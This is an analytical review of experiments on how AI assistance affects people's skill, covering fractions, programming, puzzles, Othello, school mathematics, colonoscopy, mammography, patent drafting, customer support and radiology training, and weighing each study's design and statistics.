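In the second fractions experiment, both groups lost a sidebar, but their instructions still differed. The researchers encouraged the control group to use pen and paper and take their time. They told the AI group to feel free to ask ChatGPT for hints, answers or solutions, and that it wouldn't be available for some problems. AI users who followed these instructions might have started the test without paper.

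A few changes to the design would help separate these explanations. Some people could spend the practice period on an unrelated task. If AI users did worse than this group, which hadn't practised, that would be a sign of real loss. Paying for correct answers would reduce differences in motivation. A test the next day, or a few unrelated problems before the test, would give people time to get over the surprise. A group that copied answers from a printed key would show whether any source of ready answers has the same effect as the chatbot. Liu and colleagues tested everyone immediately, paid a flat rate and had neither comparison group.

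### People who mainly asked for answers

After the test in the second fractions experiment, Liu and colleagues asked the AI group how they had used the chatbot. The pretest scores in the table below are approximate because they are calculated from the reported changes.

| Main use of the chatbot | People | Pretest solved | Test solved | Test skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting answers | 189 | 76% | 65% | 13% |
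| Hints or clarification | 82 | 71% | 76% | 5% |
| None | 37 | 78% | 89% | 7% |
| Control group | 277 | 76% | 77% | 7% |

The losses were concentrated among the 61% who said they mainly took answers. People who asked for hints did about as well as the control group. But people chose for themselves how to use the chatbot, so this comparison doesn't establish that taking answers caused the losses or that hints are harmless.

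The people who said they hadn't used it show how much this can matter. Most of them worked through the problems alone, as the control group did, yet they scored 12 points higher. They are unlikely to have learned anything from a chatbot they didn't use. They were probably more determined than the average participant, or better at harder fractions in a way that three easy pretest problems didn't detect. Those who took answers may have differed in the opposite direction, for instance by wanting to collect their flat payment quickly. People described their use after the test, so a bad result may also have influenced what they said.

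Comparing the full randomly assigned groups gives a more cautious estimate. If the chatbot made no difference to the 12% who ignored it, the 6-point gap between the groups implies an average loss of about 7 points among the people who used it. If hints made no difference either, those who took answers lost about 10 points on average. To test whether hints are safer, researchers would have to randomly assign some people to a chatbot that gives only hints, much as a school mathematics experiment did with a more restricted version of GPT-4.

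### Learning a new programming library

An experiment with new material can rule out deskilling, because people can't lose a skill they never had. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks in Trio, a Python library for writing programs that do several things at once. None of the programmers had used Trio before. One task was to write a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran. The programmers had up to 35 minutes, and a randomly chosen half could use an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the complete solution to either task.

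Everyone then took a quiz without AI. They had to find errors in code, explain what code did and answer questions about Trio's main concepts. The AI group scored 17 percentage points lower (0.74 standard deviations). Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works and where Shen held a fellowship, reports averages of 50% for the AI group and 67% for the group without it, although its chart shows about 65% for the latter. With only 26 people per group, the true difference could plausibly be from about 4 to 30 points.

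Anthropic sells coding assistants, so it has a commercial interest in how people understand this result. The result is unfavourable to such products, which makes bias towards them less likely. But the company's announcement recommends modes that it and other companies have designed to help users learn.

Missed practice is the most natural explanation for the gap in quiz scores. The two groups spent similar amounts of time on the tasks, about 23 minutes with AI and 25 without, and the difference was not statistically significant. Several people in the AI group spent up to 11 minutes of that time writing questions to the assistant. The control group made more errors, some of them involving the same concepts as the quiz, and had to fix them themselves. The gap was largest on the questions about finding errors in code.

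Surprise is a weaker explanation here than in the fractions experiments, because the programmers knew that a quiz would follow, and it was a separate stage with a new kind of task for both groups. Motivation is harder to rule out, because the researchers had told everyone to work as fast as possible. A programmer who expected to use Trio at work for the next year would have had more reason to read the assistant's code before submitting it.

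Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings and sorted 24 of the AI users into six patterns of use. The 12 who relied on the assistant to write or debug their code averaged about 33% on the quiz. The other 12, who asked it to explain concepts or code, averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the control group. Two people who had the assistant write the code and then asked follow-up questions about it scored 86%, while four who had it write everything and asked no such questions scored 39%.

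Groups of two and four people are too small to conclude much from, and programmers who ask follow-up questions might have learned more anyway. Anthropic says this analysis doesn't establish a causal link. The analysis does show that AI users could do well on the quiz.

### Puzzles in which help costs money

Researchers can influence how much people use an AI by changing its price. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026), 124 people solved puzzles by using five clues to put six objects in order. They worked alone for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes with or without an AI, then alone again for about eight minutes. Each request to the AI revealed one object's correct position and cost 1.5 cents of the participant's bonus in one group and 2.7 cents in another. A control group had no AI.

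People asked for help 6.67 times on average at the lower price and 3.33 times at the higher one. Wu, Belem and colleagues call this difference significant, but they used a one-sided test with a threshold of 10%. A standard two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.14. The difference is in the expected direction, but the weak effect of price on how often people asked for help makes it harder to measure any effect of that help on learning.

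Every group got better at the puzzles. The number of objects they placed correctly per minute started at about two and rose by 1.95 in the control group, 1.66 in the group with expensive help and 1.32 in the group with cheap help. These results suggest that people with cheap help may have learned less, not that they lost ability. The difference between the control group and the cheap-help group is uncertain, with a two-sided p-value of about 0.20.

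In the final phase, the three groups were about equally accurate, but people who had had cheap help took an average of 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for the control group and 87 for people who had had expensive help. The slower group seems to have kept trying. Participants earned 18 cents for each puzzle they solved in the final phase, while those in the experiments by Liu and colleagues earned nothing extra for a correct answer. Payment may have kept people working on problems they would otherwise have skipped, although the tasks were also different. Surprise at losing the AI probably mattered little, because participants knew it would be available only in the middle phase.

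Wu, Belem and colleagues also calculated the share of time on each puzzle that people spent working before they asked for help. Those who worked alone for a larger share improved more, while the number of requests didn't predict improvement. But people chose when to ask, and those who find puzzles difficult may both ask sooner and learn more slowly. The association also became less certain when the researchers accounted for the price of help, with a 95% interval that included zero.

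Some objects had markings that hinted at their positions, so a player who noticed the pattern could solve later puzzles faster. The researchers asked people afterwards whether they had noticed any hidden rules, but didn't analyse the answers. The experiment therefore can't show whether people with cheap help were slower because they missed these hints or because they were less practised at reasoning from the clues.

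The same laboratory had published a similar experiment in May 2026. In *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2026), 132 people solved the same type of puzzle and could ask the AI for help once per puzzle. The AI revealed the position of one object to some participants and the positions of three objects to others.

In the final phase, people who had received the small hints did somewhat worse than the control group (p = 0.08), while people who had received the large hints did not differ significantly from it. If only missed practice mattered, one would expect the large hints to do more harm. Wu, Yao and colleagues suggest that the small hints interrupted people's reasoning without making the puzzles much easier. Some of the small hints only repeated information already in the clues.

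The large hints may have helped stronger players and held weaker ones back. After using them, players who had started with above-average scores placed 5.19 objects correctly per minute, compared with 4.82 for above-average starters in the control group. Those who had started below average placed 2.63, compared with 3.36 in the control group. The weaker players had asked for help more often and earlier. Each of these subgroups contained only about 20 people, so the pattern needs a larger test.

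The two puzzle papers may share some data. They list the same ethics approval number, and each has 42 people in its control group. The AI groups must be different, because the rules for requesting help were different, but the same 42 people could have been the control group for both. Neither paper reports whether they were. Until the researchers clarify this, it would be unwise to count the papers as two independent results, because a shared control group that happened to learn unusually fast would make AI look harmful in both.

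### A board game with a coach

Some people perform no worse after a session with AI than those who worked alone. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026), inexperienced players finished a game of Othello from a late position against a computer that played perfectly. In Othello, players trap each other's discs to turn them over to their own colour, and the player with more discs at the end wins. In the study, 100 people played alone and 111 could chat with a coach based on GPT-5.5, which would give the best next move on request. Everyone then played two similar endings alone.

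People with the coach finished with an average of 27.3 of the 64 discs, compared with 21.5 for people without it. In the two later games, people who had used the coach had 0.25 more discs than the others (95% confidence interval −0.58 to 1.09, or about −0.19 to 0.35 standard deviations). This result is compatible with a modest gain or with a loss almost as large as the one in the second fractions experiment. It is hard to reconcile with a loss as large as the one in the programming study, although that study's estimate was very uncertain.

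The coach may have made up for missed practice by teaching. About 60% of its replies contained a general principle, such as the value of holding a corner, and 41% named the best move. This would fit the experiment by He and colleagues, in which medical novices improved after training with AI. But Li and colleagues admitted only people who could write a good prompt, and required those with the coach to send it at least five messages, so participants may have learned more from it than ordinary users would.

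Former AI users also felt more successful after the two games they played alone, rating their success at 2.95 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 2.51 for the others. The two groups had played about equally well, so the AI may have affected only how well people thought they played.

Players who often explained their own thinking to the coach tended to do better later without it (correlation 0.36). Those who often asked for the next move tended to do better with the coach (0.38) but worse without it (−0.22). One player, who opened with "where?!" and then typed "now?" four times, won the coached game with 33 discs but averaged 24 in the later games. Another asked about strategy but never asked for a move, and described the coach as not helpful. This player lost the coached game badly, with 19 discs, then averaged 36 alone, one of the best results in the study.

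People who explained their thinking in at least 40% of their messages finished the later games with 1.78 more discs than people who had never had the coach. The difference may reflect attentiveness rather than a benefit from thinking aloud with an AI, because people who explained their moves were probably among the more attentive players, while the group without the coach included both attentive and inattentive ones. Li and colleagues found that early measures of skill didn't explain the association, but they note that those measures were poor predictors of later play.

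The researchers tested one link experimentally by rewriting players' messages. Four AI models became more likely to answer with a move when the messages directly requested one, and they described the board more often when the messages asked about the previous move. Users can therefore change the kind of help they get by changing how they ask. To find out whether this also changes what users learn, researchers would have to randomly assign people to explain their thinking.

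### ChatGPT and general ability tests

Benítez, Ceballos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency Without Cognitive Change*, also found no difference after people stopped using AI, but their evidence is much weaker. They report randomly assigning 30 adults to do eight activities with or without ChatGPT, though some of their statistics imply 31 participants. The study lasted longer than the others, with two sessions a week for four weeks. But each session had a different activity, such as a crossword, a trivia quiz or a reading exercise, so nobody practised any of them for long.

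The ChatGPT group did much better on the crossword, the trivia quiz and a set of reasoning problems, but not on riddles or brainstorming. Before and after the four weeks, everyone took four parts of a standard intelligence test without AI, covering arithmetic, vocabulary, similarities between words and missing details in pictures. The change in scores didn't differ significantly between the two groups on any part.

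With about 15 people per group, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if that difference was about one standard deviation or larger, which is several times the gap in the second fractions experiment. Even a large study might have found nothing with these tests, because one crossword is unlikely to change anyone's vocabulary, whether they solve it alone or copy the answers. The groups also spent different amounts of time on the activities, which makes it harder to attribute any change, or lack of change, to ChatGPT.

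Benítez and colleagues conclude that AI made people more efficient without changing their underlying abilities. But general ability can stay the same while a particular skill gets better or worse. The programmers who learned less about Trio would probably have done as well as the others on a vocabulary test. To test for such an effect, the researchers would have had to give both groups another crossword to solve without ChatGPT.

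## Studies over weeks and months in classrooms, clinics and offices

A 15-minute session, like those in the experiments by Liu and colleagues, can show what people missed while a chatbot did their work, but not whether they would have caught up by the end of the month. Over a longer period, a student can ask her teacher about what she didn't understand, a doctor can get out of practice, and an office worker can pick up good habits from an AI assistant. Longer studies allow time for these changes, but they are harder to control, and some of the largest measured only what people did while the AI was available.

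### Mathematics in a Turkish high school

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested two GPT-4 chatbots on nearly 1,000 students at a large high school in Turkey. The students came from about fifty ordinary classes in the ninth to eleventh grades and had four 90-minute sessions in the autumn of 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some practised with an open version that would supply answers, others used a guided tutor with safeguards that pushed them to work on the problem themselves, and a control group practised without AI.

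During practice, students with the open chatbot scored 48% higher than the control group, and students with the tutor scored 127% higher. Each session ended with an exam that everyone took without AI. Students who had used the open chatbot scored 17% lower than the control group, while those who had used the tutor did not differ significantly from it. These percentages are relative to the control group's score, so if that group had averaged 50 out of 100 in the exam, the open-chatbot group would have averaged 41.5.

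The students did not choose their tool or how much guidance it gave, so the experiment is better evidence about guidance than the fractions study by Liu and colleagues, in which people decided whether to ask for hints or answers. An earlier version of the school paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, suggests that students tried to use the open chatbot as a "crutch" and, when this worked, did worse on their own. They were studying the topics at school at the time, so missed practice is a more likely cause than the loss of a skill they already had.

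But the two tools probably differed in more than how much of the answer they revealed. Nobody can score above 100%, so if the tutor group scored 127% more than the control group in practice, the control group averaged at most 44% and the open-chatbot group at most 65%. Students who copied a correct answer to every problem would have scored close to 100%, so either the open chatbot often gave wrong answers, or students often didn't ask it or didn't finish. The tutor's help may therefore have been more accurate as well as more demanding, and some students in the open-chatbot group may have done badly in the exam because they learned a wrong method.

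The tutor more than doubled practice scores but produced no detectable gain on the exam, though it may still have helped or harmed a little. Tsipursky (2026), in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, points out that a school looking only at the practice work might have concluded that both tools had dramatically improved learning.

In a randomised experiment in higher education, Reyes found that students learned more with generative AI, and found evidence of two reasons. Students spent less time drafting text and more time reading and searching for information, and they reported enjoying their learning more. If the change in how they spent their time explains the gains, AI took over work that was teaching them relatively little, whereas the open chatbot in the Turkish school could do students' practice for them.

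A recent meta-analysis, *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, found that the length of the intervention made no significant difference to the effect. This is weak evidence that time doesn't matter, because longer studies also differ from shorter ones in their students, subjects and tests. The analysis also found no significant differences by subject, type of task or version of the model, so it may not have had enough data to detect them.

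### Colonoscopies before and after the software arrived

Experienced doctors, unlike most of the Turkish students, already have a skill they could lose. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined records from four Polish endoscopy centres that had introduced software to mark possible adenomas on the screen during a colonoscopy. The doctors had each performed at least 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had the software on some days but not others, as Scientific American reports. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived with 648 from the three months after, all performed without AI.

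The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of the earlier colonoscopies (28.4%) and 145 of the later ones (22.4%). Sánchez gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the fall. Treating all 1,443 colonoscopies as independent produces that interval, but only 19 doctors performed them. If a few of them did worse than usual for three months, the overall rate could fall noticeably, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

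The mix of patients may also have changed after the software arrived. Suppose doctors consistently find adenomas in 40% of high-risk patients and 20% of everyone else. The overall rate would fall from 28.4% to 22.4% if the share of high-risk patients fell from 42% to 12%, even though the doctors' skill hadn't changed. A shift that large would probably have been obvious in the records, but a smaller one could explain part of the fall.

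Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for some of the other differences between the colonoscopies. Before adjustment, the odds of finding an adenoma after the software arrived were about 0.73 times the earlier odds. After adjustment, they were 0.69 times as high (confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). The factors they adjusted for therefore don't explain the fall, although factors missing from the records might.

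Season and workload are harder to adjust for. Two consecutive three-month periods have different holidays and perhaps different waiting lists. A doctor with more patients a day may spend less time looking at each bowel. The software could also have changed which patients doctors examined without it. If a centre scheduled patients with worrying symptoms for days when the software was available, the colonoscopies on other days would find fewer adenomas, even if every doctor was as good as before.

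Researchers could remove many of these problems by following similar centres that never got the software. If detection there had fallen by 4 points over the same months, only 2 of the 6 points lost in the Polish centres could be attributed to AI. Randomly assigning doctors to work with or without the software would be better still, because a centre that decides to buy it may be changing in other ways too.

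If AI did cause the fall, the doctors may have got used to waiting for a mark to appear and searched less actively on days when none would, rather than become worse at recognising adenomas. The breast-screening readers similarly looked less at cancers the AI had missed, although the endoscopists, unlike them, knew the software was off. A habit like this could disappear after a reminder, while lost skill would need retraining. Sánchez notes that the study can't show whether the cause was cognitive, behavioural or organisational, or whether the decline lasted.

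### What patients gain while the software is on

In a randomised trial of 685 colonoscopy patients, Repici and colleagues found adenomas in 54.8% of patients when doctors used AI and 40.4% when they did not. In a randomised trial of 1,058 patients, Wang and colleagues found them in 29.1% with AI and 20.3% without it. Sánchez, who reviews both trials, notes that most of the extra adenomas in Repici's trial were less than 10 mm across. Neither trial tested whether fewer patients later developed or died of bowel cancer.

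These gains are larger than the fall in Poland. Suppose, pessimistically, that the software caused the whole 6-point fall in detection in colonoscopies done without it. If it added 8.8 points whenever it was on, as in the trial by Wang and colleagues, a clinic that used it in more than about 41% of colonoscopies would find adenomas in more patients overall. With the 14.4-point gain that Repici and colleagues found, the threshold would be about 29%. The calculation is rough because it combines doctors and patients from different places. It suggests that a clinic with reliable access to the software could find adenomas in more patients, while one that had it once a week might not.

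The largest randomised test is MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial in which researchers assigned almost 106,000 women either to AI-supported reading of their mammograms or to standard reading by two radiologists. Sensitivity was significantly higher with AI, at 80.5% compared with 73.8% without it. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom the screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. Radiologists in the AI group also had 44% less reading to do.

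To calculate sensitivity, the researchers needed to know how many cancers each method had missed. They used the interval cancers that appeared before the next screening:

sensitivity = cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

With AI, screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, and another 1.55 per 1,000 appeared before the next round (interval cancers), so screening caught 80.5% of the total. With standard reading, the figures were 5.0 and 1.76, or about 74%. Most of the improvement comes from the additional 1.4 cancers per 1,000 women found at screening, because the difference in interval cancers was small.

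Most of those additional cancers would apparently not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Some may have been dangerous cancers that doctors could now treat earlier, and others may have been overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have harmed the woman. Women in the AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 compared with 89), which is encouraging, but the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

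The MASAI trial is strong evidence that radiologists and AI together can find more cancers with less work. It did not test how well radiologists read scans once the AI was taken away, although reading 44% fewer scans also gives them less practice. The researchers randomly assigned women, not radiologists, to the AI and standard groups. If the same radiologists read scans for both groups, and using AI made them worse at reading without it, the standard group's results would have been worse and the AI would have seemed more helpful than it was.

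The detection rates show little sign of this. Standard reading found 5.1 cancers per 1,000 among the first 80,033 women and 5.0 among all women in the trial. With AI, the rates were 6.1 and 6.4, so detection with AI did not decline as the trial went on. These rates are only a crude check on skill, because they also depend on how many of the women had cancer.

### Patent lawyers after three months

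Unlike any of these clinical studies, *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* (Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned professionals to use AI for months and then tested them without it. The professionals were patent lawyers, who write the documents that define an invention and which uses of it the owner can forbid. Their choice of words matters a great deal, because calling a part "essential" when it isn't may let a competitor avoid the patent by leaving that part out.

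Park's (2026) detailed Korean summary of the paper, *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과*, describes the procedure. The experiment began with 133 lawyers at 11 US firms. The researchers randomly assigned 90 of them to use InFlow, an unreleased Google writing tool, in their daily work. It could rewrite a passage, insert new text, comment on a draft and look for inconsistencies. The other 43 lawyers kept their usual legal software and got no generative AI writing tool until the experiment ended.

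After about 10 days and again after about 90, the lawyers drafted part of a patent from an inventor's notes and drawings, and those with InFlow could use it. Without knowing who had used AI, two lawyers from a separate firm graded each draft on qualities such as technical accuracy and whether the patent would stand up in court. Drafts by lawyers with InFlow scored 0.34 standard deviations higher in the first round and 0.38 higher in the second. The gain was larger for lawyers with less than seven years' experience.

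At the end of the three months, everyone also corrected a patent draft full of errors without AI. Senior lawyers who had used InFlow scored 0.45 standard deviations higher than senior lawyers who hadn't. Junior lawyers showed no average gain. Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?*, by Autor and Rodchenko, also reports that juniors who had used InFlow had more high scores and more low ones than juniors who hadn't.

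*The economist behind the 'China shock' says AI is a paradoxical 'skill-disequalizer'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes a written reply in which Autor concluded that AI is "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer". On this view, lawyers must already understand patents well enough to judge an assistant's suggestions before they can learn from them. This is plausible, but the experiment was too small to establish it, because only 24 juniors took the test without AI and seven of them were in the control group.

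| | With InFlow | Control | Estimated effect, in standard deviations | Approximate 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior lawyers | 45 | 22 | 0.45 | ±0.5 |
| Junior lawyers | 17 | 7 | About 0 | ±0.9 |

The margins in the table come from a simple calculation that assumes scores varied equally in all four groups. The paper's own estimates may be more precise if they adjust for other differences between the lawyers. Even so, the juniors' result is compatible with either a gain as large as the seniors' or a serious loss. The 0.45 difference between the two effects has a margin of about ±1.0, so it is weak evidence that seniors learned more. The wider spread among juniors is just as uncertain, because seven people are too few to show how much junior lawyers' scores normally vary.

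The result for senior lawyers is more informative. If the rough margin is about right, three months with InFlow is unlikely to have made them much worse at correcting drafts, and it may have made them considerably better. But the comparison could have favoured them. An AI had written the faulty draft, and after three months of reading AI-written text they may have known what kinds of mistakes to expect. That might have helped them less with a draft by a human colleague. The researchers had also offered the InFlow group extra training materials, including a library of prompts for patent work.

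Correcting a draft is also close to what the InFlow users did every day, since they had to check what the tool had written. Nobody tested how well they could draft a patent without the tool, because they had it when they drafted at both 10 and 90 days. Their unaided drafting could have got worse while their reviewing improved, and the experiment would have detected only the improvement.

The trial's registration, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (Autor, 2025), allowed for up to 350 participants and included a correction exercise in both rounds. The published comparison has one only at the end, so it can't show whether juniors improved, stayed the same or got worse over the three months. Of the 133 lawyers, 42 did not complete that final exercise. Dropout was similar in the InFlow group (31%) and the control group (33%), so there is no obvious imbalance of the kind that distorted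 the first fractions experiment.

Google had an interest in the outcome. It made the tool, ran and funded the study, and employed all six of Autor's co-authors. It was also a client of the participating law firms. The independent grading reduces the risk that this affected the scores, and the result for juniors does not make the tool look good. During the experiment, Google's engineers added features to the tool and moved its chat function to a newer model, so the lawyers did not all learn from exactly the same version.

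### When the assistant goes down at a call centre

Novices seem to have done better in customer support. Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025) studied 5,172 agents at a firm that introduced an AI assistant, which suggested replies to customers' technical problems during live conversations. The assistant had learned from millions of earlier conversations, including those of the firm's best workers (Leigh, 2026, *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital*). Agents resolved 15% more problems per hour on average, and the less experienced and less skilled ones resolved about 30% more. With the assistant, agents with two months' experience in the job matched those with six.

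An agent could achieve this by sending the suggested replies, without learning anything. But the assistant sometimes stopped working, so the researchers could see how agents performed without it. Tsipursky reports that agents who had used the assistant kept some of their productivity gains during outages. The less experienced agents had also begun to communicate with customers more like the strongest performers did.

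Outages have some advantages over a laboratory test. The agents were doing their real jobs with their usual incentives. Any surprise or annoyance at losing the assistant would have lowered their performance and hidden some of what they had learned. A long outage also gives agents time to get used to working alone, which people who lose a chatbot for only three fraction problems may not have.

The evidence still has weaknesses. Agents improve with experience even without AI, so those who use it should be compared with agents who have worked equally long without it. Outages may also occur on unusual days. If the technical failure that stops the assistant also causes hundreds of customers to call about one simple fault, agents will resolve more problems per hour because the problems are easier. The firm also decided how to introduce the assistant instead of assigning it at random. Tsipursky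 therefore treats the result as suggestive.

If the agents did learn, an assistant can teach without withholding answers. The call-centre assistant supplied complete replies, much as the open chatbot in Turkey supplied answers. Tsipursky suggests that agents learned because they could revise a suggestion, see how the customer reacted and apply the lesson to the next case. A student who copies a solution, by contrast, may skip the practice the exercise was meant to provide.

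The content of the answers may also matter. A good reply to a customer is an example of what an agent needs to produce. If the assistant suggests asking which version of the software the customer has, the agent can ask the same question tomorrow without help. A student who copies "x = 7" can't use that answer on the next equation, and she learns the method only if she reads and understands the steps. No experiment has tested these explanations against each other.

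### Why the longer studies disagree

The table compares the studies by length of AI use, type of help, users' experience and results without AI.

| Study | Time with AI | Help | Users | Result without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, open chatbot | Up to 6 hours over four sessions | Answers on request | Students learning the topics | 17% below control group |
| School mathematics, tutor | Up to 6 hours over four sessions | Guidance | Students learning the topics | No significant difference |
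| Polish colonoscopy | Up to three months | Marks on the screen | Experienced doctors | 6 points lower than before |
| Swedish mammography | Length of the trial | Support for reading scans | Screening radiologists | Not tested |
| Patent drafting | About three months | Text, comments and checks | Senior and junior lawyers | Seniors higher, juniors unclear |
| Customer support | Varied | Suggested replies | Mostly compared by experience and skill | Some gains remained |

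In this table, more time with AI doesn't go with worse results. The students did worse after a few hours, while senior lawyers did as well or better after three months. But the table gives only one result for each group, so it can't show how the effect changes within one person over months. Someone could get worse in the first month and recover in the third, after learning when to use the assistant. The Turkish students took an exam without AI in every session, but they had only four sessions.

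Experience doesn't explain the pattern either. Autor's idea that people need a foundation before they can learn from AI fits the lawyers, but the newest support agents gained most while they had the assistant, and some of that gain seems to have lasted. The Polish doctors had plenty of experience, but it didn't protect them if the fall in their detection rate was real.

The results fit better with the narrower idea that people get worse at the parts of a job the AI takes over and maintain or improve their skill at the parts they still do. Students with the open chatbot could avoid solving problems, which they then had to do on the exam. The software in Poland searched the screen for adenomas, which doctors have to do themselves when they work without it. Lawyers with InFlow still had to review text, which was the skill the test measured. Support agents still had to deal with each customer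 and see whether the reply worked.

It is easy to find a rule that fits a handful of studies after seeing their results, but this one can be tested. If it is right, the senior lawyers should show less benefit, or even a loss, when they draft a patent without InFlow. The rule also suggests that the tutor in Turkey prevented the loss by leaving students to solve the problems themselves, although the tutor's apparently greater accuracy could have helped too.

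Many large studies provide no evidence for or against this idea, because they measured only assisted work. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a six-month randomised experiment in which half of 7,137 office workers received an AI tool in their email, document and meeting programs. It measured how their work patterns changed, which can't show what they could still do alone. Sánchez makes the related point that medical researchers usually design trials large enough to detect a benefit, but seldom large enough to detect harm. The best evidence therefore tends to come from people who still have the AI, while the evidence about what happens without it comes from 19 endoscopists, 24 junior lawyers and the hours when a call centre's software was down.

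## Experiments on learning to tell cases apart

Radiologists have to learn which visible features of a nodule go with cancer. An AI that estimates the probability of cancer for every scan could give trainees examples to learn from. In two preregistered experiments (with plans recorded beforehand), He and colleagues tested whether 576 medical trainees at a Chinese teaching hospital learned from such examples.

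All the trainees heard a one-hour lecture on lung disease, then watched the workshop on ten real cases. In the AI version, a green outline marked each nodule, and the screen showed the estimated probability of cancer and measurements such as volume and density. The other version had the same cases and instructor but not these additions. The trainees then judged 30 new scans as benign or malignant. Surgery had confirmed that half were malignant, and the benign nodules had shown no important change in three years. The AI classified 25 of the 30 correctly, and the trainees knew that it could be wrong. The top 3% won about $29 each.

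### AI in the workshop, during the task or both

In the first experiment, the researchers used a 2 × 2 design and randomly assigned 84 trainees to each combination of workshop (with or without AI) and task (with or without AI). The table shows their accuracy.

| | No AI during the task | AI during the task |
|---|---|---|
| No AI in the workshop | 67.8% | 75.5% |
| AI in the workshop | 71.0% | 81.3% |

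The left-hand column is a withdrawal test, in which trainees did the task without AI. Those who had seen AI in the workshop scored 3.2 percentage points higher than those who had never had it (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 6.3), or about one more correct scan out of 30. Among trainees who had AI during the task, the workshop with AI raised scores by 5.8 points, but the difference between the two gains was not statistically significant.

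Part of the 3.2-point gain came from a weaker tendency to call nodules malignant. Trainees who never had AI recognised 79% of the cancers but also, by subtraction, called 43% of the benign nodules malignant. After the AI workshop, these rates were 75% and 33%. d′, which here measures how well people tell malignant scans from benign ones, rose from about 0.97 to 1.11. If the trainees had only become less inclined to call nodules malignant, their accuracy would have reached about 68.5%, so most of the gain came from telling the scans apart better. A hospital might still worry about the extra missed cancers, although that difference was not statistically significant.

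All the trainees judged the same 30 scans, and the confidence interval doesn't account for this, so a gain of one scan might disappear with a different set. The AI workshop also contained more information than the other one, so a teacher who supplied the same probabilities and measurements might have taught just as much.

### Practising with the AI, then working without it

He and colleagues then recruited 240 other trainees. One group never had AI. A second had the ordinary workshop, full AI assistance on the first 15 scans and none on the last 15. A third had AI only in the workshop, in a reduced version that showed the outlined nodule and the probability but no measurements.

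Everyone judged the last 15 scans unaided. The group that had never had AI scored 77.8%. Trainees who had practised with the AI scored 87.7%, an advantage of 9.9 points (95% confidence interval 6.0 to 13.8). Trainees who had seen the reduced version in the workshop scored 82.4%, an advantage of 4.7 points (0.7 to 8.6).

The practice result is surprising because in other experiments people did worse after a chatbot gave them answers. Here the AI offered a complete answer to every practice case, and its users did better once it was removed. The reduced workshop's result suggests that trainees can work out for themselves what malignant nodules look like, without a list of measurements to copy.

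He and colleagues write that the reduced workshop in the second experiment had a smaller effect than the full workshop in the first. But its effect on accuracy was larger (4.7 points against 3.2). Its effect on their confidence-weighted score looks smaller (12.8 against 20.5), but that score is a total over all the scans, and the second experiment counted half as many scans.

The two experiments are hard to compare because the second set of trainees seems to have been stronger. While the practice group in the second experiment had the AI, they followed 86% of its correct suggestions and rejected 76% of its wrong ones. This means they got between 83% and 86% of those scans right, depending on how many of the AI's five errors fell in the first half. Trainees in the first experiment who had the same workshop and the same AI averaged 75.5% over all 30 scans. To find out whether the measurements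 help, researchers would have to compare the full and reduced workshops among trainees from the same pool.

The choice of control group also favoured the AI. Trainees without it judged 15 scans and never found out which they had got wrong, while the AI group saw a mostly accurate label on each. The experiment shows that practice with answers teaches more than practice without them, but not that AI teaches more than a supervisor or a file of old scans with biopsy results attached.

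The test followed immediately and used the same kind of scan, so it measured near transfer on the first day. Its single score also combined two skills, because without the green outline trainees had to find the nodule as well as judge it.

### Why a complete answer might still teach

He and colleagues attribute this to the scan staying visible beside the prediction. A trainee might see a ragged nodule with a probability of 90%, then a smooth one with 8%, then another ragged one with 85%. After enough of these pairs, she can start to predict the number from the image. By contrast, a programmer who asks a chatbot for finished code may never look at the steps behind it.

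The researchers add that learners must be motivated to look, and they think the prizes helped. But every trainee could see the scan and win a prize, so the study couldn't isolate the effect of either. A direct test would hide the scan from some trainees as soon as the probability appeared, and pay some trainees a flat rate instead of offering them prizes.

Having to look at the scan can't be the whole explanation, because trainees could have copied the AI. Calling a nodule malignant whenever the AI's estimated probability was at least 50% would have scored 83.3%, more than either group that had AI during the task in the first experiment. Those groups rejected 23% and 16% of the AI's correct suggestions. This underreliance lowered their scores at the time, but it also suggests that they were forming their own opinions. Medical trainees who expect to read scans for a living have more reason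 to form their own opinions than people doing fractions for a flat payment.

### Whether training helped people catch wrong advice

He and colleagues also argue that the AI workshop made trainees better at deciding when to override the AI. They compared the two groups that had AI during the task, one of which had also used it in the workshop. Because the AI displayed a probability, they tried two cutoffs above which its output would count as a verdict of "malignant".

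| Cutoff for "malignant" | AI verdicts that were wrong | Right verdicts rejected, ordinary workshop | Right verdicts rejected, AI workshop | Wrong verdicts rejected, ordinary workshop | Wrong verdicts rejected, AI workshop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 of 30 | 22.8% | 15.5% | 66.7% | 65.5% |
| 95% | 13 of 30 | 20.7% | 18.6% | 70.5% | 81.2% |

Trainees from the AI workshop accepted more correct verdicts when the cutoff was 50%, but they caught no more wrong ones. They seem to have caught many more wrong verdicts when the cutoff was 95%.

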